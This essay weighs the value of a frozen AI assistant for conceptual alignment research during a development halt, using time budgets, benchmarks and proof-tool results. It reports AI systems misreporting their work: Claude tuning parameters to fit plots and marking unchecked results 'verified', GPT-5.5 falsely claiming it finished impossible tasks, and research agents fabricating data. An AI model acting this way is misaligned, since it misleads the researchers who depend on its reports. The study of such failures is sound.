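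Another participant proposed two more modest standards. An assistant should raise the considerations it knows about, and it shouldn't be much worse than human researchers at raising important ones. Carlsmith added that other fields face the same difficulty, since someone who asks an AI for a more efficient model design also can't tell which designs it failed to suggest. But missing an objection can leave a false conclusion uncorrected, rather than just wasting some computing power as missing a better design does.

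A theorist could estimate how much is missing by comparing two lists, as ecologists do when they count fish by catching them twice. Suppose one assistant finds 12 objections to a definition and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second assistant found half of the first one's objections. If the two searched independently, it presumably found half of all the objections there are, so the total is about

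10 / (6/12) = 20.

Together, the lists contain 16 objections, which leaves an estimated four missing. The real number is probably higher, because models tend to miss the same objections, which makes their lists overlap more and lowers the estimate.

### What lasting disagreement proves

Experts disagree about which existing alignment work is good, which suggests that good work is not easy to recognise. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano. Yudkowsky said they still couldn't work out who was right, even though both men were honest and human, and he expected them to do worse with an AI that might be lying.

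Disagreement sets a minimum on how often experts are wrong. Suppose two experts judge the same 100 papers as sound or unsound and differ on 30. One of them must be wrong about each of those 30, so they have made at least 30 mistakes in 200 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 15%. The true rate could be much higher, because both may be wrong about some of the other 70. Carlsmith gives no such count for alignment research, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. But the dispute does show that ten years of argument did not settle a central question for many intelligent readers.

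Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how hard the whole alignment problem is, which depends on dozens of separate judgements. Their disagreement doesn't show that smaller questions would also go unresolved. When Cooper and colleagues' raters discussed individual critiques, they resolved nearly all of their large disagreements within a day. Yudkowsky himself makes an exception for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because he thinks people can see whether its results are good. The field is also young, and Christiano argues that society has put very little effort into alignment so far, so MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is weak evidence that none exists.

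Every field has some disagreement. Carlsmith mentions people who believe the Earth is flat, but nobody treats their views as evidence that geography is uncertain. Geographers can ignore them because it is clear who the experts are, but in conceptual fields people dispute that too. A reader of his essay attributed the difference to whether evidence can settle disputes. Supporters of plate tectonics could keep collecting evidence until the doubters gave in. Philosophers can't do this, so a bad idea can survive, and its supporters can rise to senior posts and hire others who share it.

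Research without AI has the same weakness. As Carlsmith notes, anyone who expects people to solve alignment by themselves assumes they could recognise a solution. He also worries that if experts still disagreed after far more research, the people making the important decisions could easily stay wrong. During a halt, an assistant might therefore help a theorist find a correct argument that never persuades the governments deciding whether to end the halt.

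### A time budget

How much checking an assistant's work is worth depends on a few numbers, which an invented example can make clear. Suppose a theorist needs 40 hours to reach a result unaided. An assistant's draft takes 1 hour to obtain and 10 hours to check, so checking is four times as fast as producing. If half of the drafts are right, each sound result costs

(1 + 10) / 0.5 = 22 hours,

and the theorist works almost twice as fast as before. If only a fifth are right, each sound result costs 11 / 0.2 = 55 hours, and the theorist would do better alone. The two methods break even when 27.5% of the drafts are right. Christiano can therefore be correct that checking is much easier than producing, and the assistant can still waste time.

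The calculation so far assumes that the theorist catches every bad draft. Suppose they miss one in five and accept every good one. If half of 100 drafts are right, they accept 50 good drafts and 10 bad ones, so 17% of the accepted work is wrong. If a fifth are right, they accept 20 good drafts and 16 bad ones, so 44% is wrong.

These missed errors also make the assistant look better than it is. In the second case, the theorist accepts 36 drafts after 1,100 hours, or one every 31 hours. They would conclude that the assistant saves them 9 hours per result, but each sound result took 15 hours longer than it would have without the assistant.

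A second check catches more bad drafts but takes more time. Suppose a colleague spends another 10 hours on each draft the theorist accepts, and also misses a fifth of the bad ones, independently of the theorist.

| | Half of drafts right | A fifth of drafts right |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per sound result, one check | 22 | 55 |
| Apparent hours per accepted result, one check | 18 | 31 |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong, one check | 17% | 44% |
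| Hours per sound result, two checks | 34 | 73 |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong, two checks | 4% | 14% |

With good drafts, the second check makes the results much more reliable but uses up two thirds of the time saved. If the colleague tends to miss the same errors as the theorist, the check takes just as long but improves reliability much less.

Under this budget, Wentworth and Lorell could also find assistants useless for new ideas without losing much time to them, because nonsense is quick to reject. Suppose that a fifth of the drafts are right, but the theorist can throw out three quarters of the bad ones after an hour. The average draft then takes 5.6 hours to obtain and check, and each sound result takes 28 hours instead of 55. Slop takes longer to check because a reader has to go through nearly all of it before finding the fault, if they find it at all.

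Extra drafts don't help once there are more than people can check. Five theorists each working 40 hours a week can check about 18 drafts, whether the assistant writes 20 or 2,000. If half of those 18 are right, the theorists get nine sound results a week instead of the five they would have produced alone. If a fifth are right, they get fewer than four. To get more, they need drafts that are right more often or take less time to check.

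The example understates the benefit of assistants in two ways. A theorist's own work is sometimes wrong too, and if a fifth of it were, each sound result would take 50 hours on average instead of 40. A bad draft may also contain a useful objection. But the example may also overstate the benefit, because the theorist learns things from 40 hours of their own work that they may not learn from reading drafts, and some of that knowledge lets them spot mistakes.

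### A physicist checks a paper

Schwartz's account of his physics paper is the most detailed record of an expert checking an AI's theoretical work. He chose a problem that would be easy to supervise, a technical calculation of the kind he gives second-year graduate students, and he was confident he could do it himself. Claude Opus 4.5 divided it into 102 tasks, with help from two other models, and had a 20-page draft after three days. Before he read the draft, the equations seemed right and the plots matched his expectations.

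Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for its errors. When he asked for a band showing the uncertainty in the prediction, Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because it decided it was too large, then smoothed the curve. The formula the whole paper depended on was also wrong, because Claude had carried it over unchanged from a different physical system. Schwartz didn't notice at first, and needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. Claude corrected the formula once he told it which part to derive again.

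Claude would write "verified" when it hadn't checked, and one supposed verification used coefficients that appear nowhere in the paper. After finding one error it tended to stop looking, so Schwartz kept asking until it found nothing new. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. The models caught many of one another's mistakes, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong, but Schwartz still found a few places where all three had missed a term.

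Schwartz still saved a lot of time. Duraisamy (2026) quotes his estimate that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, compared with two weeks with Claude. That is a speedup of six to eleven times, which Schwartz rounds to ten. The estimate is one person's guess about work he didn't do alone, on a project he picked because it suited the experiment. But even if he overestimated by a factor of three, the project went at least twice as fast with Claude, including the time he spent checking.

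Conceptual research lacks several things that made this possible. Physicists have standard tests for such calculations, such as whether they reduce to known results in simple cases. Schwartz had to tell Claude which tests to run, but each took Claude about five minutes, while a student who didn't know how to do them might have needed two weeks. Each test exposed mistakes. The nearest thing to a standard test for a definition of shutdown is a list of awkward cases, such as the locked door and the broken button, and a definition can pass all of them but fail on one that nobody has listed. Schwartz also knew roughly what the answer should look like, which a theorist looking for a new concept usually doesn't.

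The outcome also depended heavily on the expert, because someone who trusted the first professional-looking draft would have finished in three days and published a wrong result.

### When the checking fails

People can accept a false proof for years even when its author is doing their best. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests by Feldman and Karbasi in which AI models wrote compelling but false proofs of fairly easy conjectures. They also report that when OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, it falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. An expert who knows this will ignore a model's claims of success, but then has to check all of its work.

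Some faults can't be seen in the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah gave two automated research systems a task whose correct answer they knew. The systems picked favourable tests and chose which results to report after seeing them. They often used only part of a dataset, or made up new data, without disclosing it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah concluded that peer reviewers would miss most of this, and recommended auditing the full record of what a system did. This process-focused evaluation could also help with conceptual work, since an assistant's notes might contain an objection that it left out of the essay. The time spent reading the notes would have to come out of the 10 hours, though.

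General-purpose models are not yet dependable enough by default to save those hours by reviewing other AIs' work. Le Guellec and colleagues added a deliberate error to each of 200 recently published journal papers and had four models review them. Most of the reviews missed the error. The verdicts also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every paper, which would save a theorist no time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for only minor revisions to most. The researchers gave the models no rubric, so better instructions might well improve the results. Three of the four models were also small and fast, and nobody checked whether the reviews' other criticisms were fair.

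Dividing the work into smaller pieces doesn't always save time either. Carlsmith cites a 2020 experiment in which the research organisation Ought split coding tasks among several people, which was less efficient than giving the whole task to one person. In alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues point out, some of the pieces still require judgement. To assess whether a new model is safe, for example, someone may have to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about it. Experts could disagree about that as much as they do about the original question. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a task is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment.

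They also suggest easier improvements, such as choosing and training reviewers carefully, requiring agents to point out their most important decisions, and having reviewers discuss their verdicts in a structured way. They doubt these would be enough for work at the edge of human ability. But these improvements could help considerably with a frozen assistant that stays near its present level, and none requires training a model.

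AI also gives reviewers more papers to read. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied preprints posted to three archives between January 2018 and June 2024, and found that researchers who adopted language models produced many more papers in all three. The study period ended before AI agents could do much of the coding and analysis, so the effect may be larger now. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* have grown by 42% since November 2022, and the journal rejects manuscripts more often when AI wrote more of the text.

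arXiv's moderators only screen papers and don't check their arguments in detail, so these figures don't show that any single paper has become harder to judge. They show that producing papers has become cheaper much faster than screening them has. A small alignment group can avoid part of this problem by asking its assistant for less. It can't control how much other groups publish, and a theorist who has to read the field's new papers to keep up will have fewer hours for checking their own drafts.

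### The tests the Institute proposes

Nobody has measured the numbers in the time budget for conceptual alignment work, but Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could measure some of them. An experimenter has to know the right answer to score people's judgement, and the proposal includes two ways to ensure this. The first uses tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. The experimenter gives non-experts different kinds of AI help and compares their verdicts with an expert's. The second uses research finished after the model's training data ended, so that the result is known but the model hasn't seen it. The supply of such research would grow every year if an assistant's weights stayed frozen.

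Experimenters could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a finished project and judge whether it continues the work as well as the human researchers did. This would test whether the agent can choose sensible next steps and carry them out. They could also have non-experts use agents to work on problems that have already been solved, varying how the team divides the work and who reviews it, to see which arrangement most often reaches the correct result. If they also recorded the hours, they could see which arrangement saves time.

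A separate test would have agents predict sets of linked events. An agent that treats linked events as independent will be too confident, which is the same mistake as counting ten papers that share an assumption as ten separate pieces of evidence. Experimenters could measure this mistake directly because the events have known outcomes.

The proposal most relevant to slop is a contest between two teams. A red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team tries to find them with help from agents. The experimenters record which kinds of error the blue team misses and which ways of reviewing catch the most. For theoretical work, the red team might take a sound essay on shutdown and change the meaning of "press" halfway through, or remove the only paragraph that mentions broken buttons. The second change would test for omissions, which a reader can't find by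 checking what is on the page. The share of altered essays that the blue team accepted would replace the invented figure of one in five, and the time it spent on each essay would replace the figure of ten hours.

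## What freezing the weights gains and loses

Each time a new model replaced an old one, researchers who had measured how often reviewers miss the assistant's errors would have to repeat much of that work. Freezing the weights would spare them this, but it would also end the gains that come with new models. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how fast models were improving at conceptual work and on how much more useful people can make an old one.

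### The points a freeze forgoes

The Conceptual Reasoning Index allows a rough estimate of the loss. Cooper and colleagues report that scores rose roughly linearly from late 2024 to August 2026, with no sign of flattening, but they don't state a yearly rate. One can estimate it from the top score in August 2026, which was 73.6, and a guess at where the best models stood about 20 months earlier. If those models scored 40, the rate was

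(73.6 − 40) / (20/12) ≈ 20 points a year.

A starting score of 30 would imply a gain of 26 Index points a year, and a starting score of 50 would imply 14. The 2025 ranking test is a partial check on this rate. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 40% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement with the expert, and GPT-5, from August 2025, got 54% of the way. That is a gain of about 17 percentage points a year, though on a different scale and with wide margins of error. A reasonable working figure is therefore 20 Index points a year.

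At that rate, a freeze in August 2025 would have left researchers with a model that scored about 54, and every six months of delay would have added ten points. The Index has an estimated ceiling of about 91, which was only 17 points away in August 2026, or less than a year of progress. Because the Index can't measure whether a model judges arguments better than its human raters do, it might show no loss from a freeze in late 2027 even if later models were better.

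The date of the freeze also matters because some changes in training improve models more than others. The first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the frontier on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. These points are not comparable with those of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. A freeze in August 2024 would have preserved the last models from before this change, and better prompts would probably not have made up the difference.

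### Better proofs from the same weights

Researchers can still get far more out of a fixed model when the task is a proof. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compared programs that connect a language model to the proof checker Lean. In an older program, the model rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback. In their program, also called h1, the model edits a file in small steps, sees Lean's errors after every edit and can search Lean's library. When Lean rejects a proof, the model summarizes what it has established and which approaches failed, then continues from there. They tested both programs with Gemini 3 Flash on 100 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, with a spending limit of $20 a problem. The model solved 18 problems with the older program and 69 with h1.

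That comparison overstates h1's advantage, because 42% of the older program's failed checks stopped at an invalid reference to Lean's library. Claude Code is a better baseline because people already use it for such work. On 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in ordinary Claude Code, 73 in Claude Code with h1's instructions and Lean tools, and 83 in h1 itself. In Claude Code the model could stop after a failed check, while h1 made it continue until it succeeded or ran out of money.

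Spending more also helps, but each further gain costs much more. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, had models try to prove or disprove open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The share they settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200 per conjecture. If the trend continued, settling 64 would take a $20,000 limit. Adamczewski found no benefit from more elaborate ways of organizing the model's work.

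It is less clear whether to let one attempt run longer or to start several. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) separates finding a strategy for an olympiad problem from carrying it out. Claude Opus got better at carrying out a strategy when it had more computing time, but not every model did. Moalla and colleagues found that on five open Erdős problems, one long attempt could succeed more often than three shorter ones and cost less. Researchers with a frozen assistant would have to find out which balance works best for their own model.

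New models still bring gains that better tools don't. In the same program, h1, Opus 4.7 proved 9 of 23 graduate-level theorems, and its direct successor, Opus 4.8, proved 13. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the algebra problems at $38 a problem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81 at $113. But Adamczewski found that the newest models were only a few points ahead of the previous generation. A freeze would therefore slow progress on proofs and make it more expensive, but it wouldn't stop it.

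### Smaller gains in judgement

Extra attempts at a proof are useful because Lean picks out the ones that work. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of proving a theorem on each try. The chance that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

Suppose the same model has a 20% chance of correctly judging whether a subtle objection succeeds. If a theorist asks it five times and accepts the majority verdict, the chance of a correct answer falls to about 6%. Voting helps on questions that a model usually gets right, but the theorist may not know which questions those are.

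Longer reasoning has a mixed record on such questions. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models in which one went through a "thinking" stage before answering and the other didn't. Some pairs were the same model on two settings, and others were two closely related models. Thinking reduced the ranking error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. Most of the changes were smaller than the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

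A newer result looks more encouraging. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that reasoning in writing cut Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error by almost a quarter, from 0.065 to 0.050. The much smaller Qwen model improved only from 0.108 to 0.100. However, this test compared written reasoning with an immediate answer, whereas the models in the 2025 test wrote out some reasoning even with thinking switched off. The new result therefore shows that a strong model judges arguments better if it reasons first, but not that it would keep improving if it reasoned for ten times as long. The Index already runs every model at its highest effort setting, so researchers couldn't expect to raise a frozen model's score by turning it up.

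Studies of related tasks suggest that the benefit of extra reasoning runs out quickly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that thinking raised accuracy on 1,037 practice questions for the American law school entrance test by 3.4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. Essentially all of Opus 4's gain came from questions about short arguments rather than reading comprehension. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that when models graded proofs written in ordinary language, about four times as much reasoning quadrupled Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost but left its agreement with the reference grades at 84%. The weaker GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% to 84%.

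More reasoning can make an answer worse. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach the right answer, keep reasoning and abandon it, usually because their logic drifts and seldom because of an arithmetic mistake. Stopping at the best moment would have improved their results considerably, but a theorist with no answer key can't tell when that moment has come. The results in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) also cast doubt on the idea that larger reasoning budgets reduce cognitive biases in models, as slow deliberation is supposed to do in people.

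Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of running several. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among three agents was little more accurate than a vote on their first answers, and the agents more often agreed on a wrong answer. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), copies of one model debated whether evidence supported a claim, but they mostly adjusted existing judgements and seldom raised new points. The questions in both studies had known answers. Extra copies might help more in an open-ended search for objections, since a theorist can use any good objection that one of them finds.

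In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case where people can't supervise the task at all. They tested ways of steering models on such tasks, including combining several predictions, against three realistic difficulties. Some methods did better than others, but none was reliable on all three.

The largest measured improvement in judging arguments came from training. On one split of the data, training Qwen for twelve passes through 262 rated critiques cut its error from 0.111 to 0.053, about seven times the improvement from written reasoning. Under a strict freeze, researchers could use rated examples only by putting them in the prompt, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the improvement this would recover.

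### A fixed model as a stable object

One advantage of a model that never changes over a series of better ones is that people can learn how it tends to behave. Researchers could record which kinds of question it gets wrong, share the record with new colleagues and keep using that record for years.

Freezing the weights could save considerable time. Suppose a theorist checks 250 of an assistant's verdicts on objections and finds that 20% are wrong. The true error rate is then probably between 15% and 25%. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so at ten minutes per verdict this audit would take about 42 hours. If a new model arrived every four months, the theorist would have to do six audits in two years, or about 250 hours of work.

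An audit can also show where not to use the assistant. In the earlier time budget, a draft took 11 hours to obtain and check, and a theorist working alone needed 40 hours for each result. Suppose half of the assistant's drafts are right overall, but the rate is 80% for proofs and 20% for definitions. A theorist who knew only the average would use the assistant for both. In 550 hours, they would get ten sound definitions with its help, but they could have produced almost 14 alone.

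There is little direct evidence that such records work for conceptual questions, but some errors do follow a pattern. For example, the untrained Qwen tends to overrate worthless critiques, especially AI-written ones. Its ratings barely changed when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it would probably make the same mistake on a new text with the same content. A theorist who knew this would give little weight to Qwen's high ratings.

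Keeping an assistant's behavior stable conflicts with eliciting its best work, though. Gemini 3 Flash couldn't solve 82 of the Putnam problems with the older program, but h1 let the same model solve at least 51 of them. New tools or instructions can change an assistant's errors as much as a new model would, so researchers would have to repeat part of the audit each time they improved their setup. They could keep one version unchanged for work they need to rely on and experiment with another.

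A record also includes only the errors that somebody noticed. If the theorist and the assistant both overlook agents that leave a broken shutdown button unrepaired, the audit will count the assistant's verdict as correct. If new models replaced the assistant, one of them might detect the problem.

Some errors remain even after people identify them. *More Debate, Same Evidence* found that rewriting a model's instructions left many mistakes in place. It can also be hard to tell a weakness of the model from a fault in its tools. All 16 of h1's attempts at one Erdős problem ended because Lean timed out, but another system solved the problem with the same language model and a specialized prover.

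A frozen assistant's knowledge also goes out of date. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 and can read up to a million tokens at once. Arb Research's review of a single year of technical AI safety had about 800 links. If each led to a text of 10,000 tokens, the year's work would come to about eight million tokens, eight times what the model can read at once. The model would have to search for what it needed, and it might not know terms researchers had adopted since the freeze.

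Adamczewski found that access to 476,000 mathematics papers didn't help models settle more conjectures. But those papers dated from 2022 or earlier, so the models may have learned much of their content in training. The result doesn't show how well a model from 2026 would handle papers published in 2036.

Notes can replace some of the learning that a freeze prevents. On 672 Putnam problems, the summaries that h1 carries from one round to the next raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's total from 554 to 598. These notes were about the problem being solved, and Lean had checked the progress they recorded. But a theorist's notes about failed definitions would have to stay useful across many problems and could contain mistakes.

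The assistant also can't just reread every correction it has been given. Gemini 3 Flash solved 72 of the 100 Putnam problems when it summarized its work after every ten steps, but only 60 when it waited up to 200 steps. Moalla and colleagues attribute the drop to models getting worse as their working text grows. After years of corrections, someone would have to choose which ones to show the assistant for each task.

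### What the extra time is worth

Calendar time may matter more than any of this. Carlsmith argues that the time available for alignment research still matters even if AI systems do most or all of the work. For conceptual research, time also matters because people have to check the work and can't speed up much.

The time budget shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a halt lasts two years, a theorist works 1,800 hours a year, and half of the frozen assistant's drafts are right. Each sound result then takes 22 hours, so the theorist gets about 164 of them. Now suppose there is no halt and a company builds superintelligence in six months, but a better model gets 70% of its drafts right. Each sound result then takes 15.7 hours, and the theorist gets 57. Even if every draft were right, the theorist would get 82, because each draft would take 11 hours to obtain and check. The theorist would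 get 90 by working for two years with no assistant.

These figures are invented, and they assume that a better model doesn't speed up checking. To match the halt, the better model would have to cut the time needed for a sound result to 5.5 hours, half the time it takes to obtain and check even a correct draft. It might do so if it could point out the weak step in an argument and people could confirm the fault quickly. The time would also appear to fall if people stopped checking carefully.

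More time also lets critics catch errors that a ten-hour review would miss, though some errors, like the one in Kempe's attempted proof of the four-color theorem, would go unnoticed for longer than any halt Carlsmith thinks likely.

Progress in algorithms limits how long a halt can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped in about 27 months, and a project with a hundredth would catch up in about 53. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a halt, but AI could also speed up research on them. He thinks the first few years of a halt would be the most valuable for alignment research in any case.

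Delay also has drawbacks, because other dangers continue and people keep dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year, and an average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year. On his rough model, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a halt could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The benefits of working with a frozen assistant may also shrink over time, since researchers would probably find the best tools and prompts early on, and each further improvement would then take more work.
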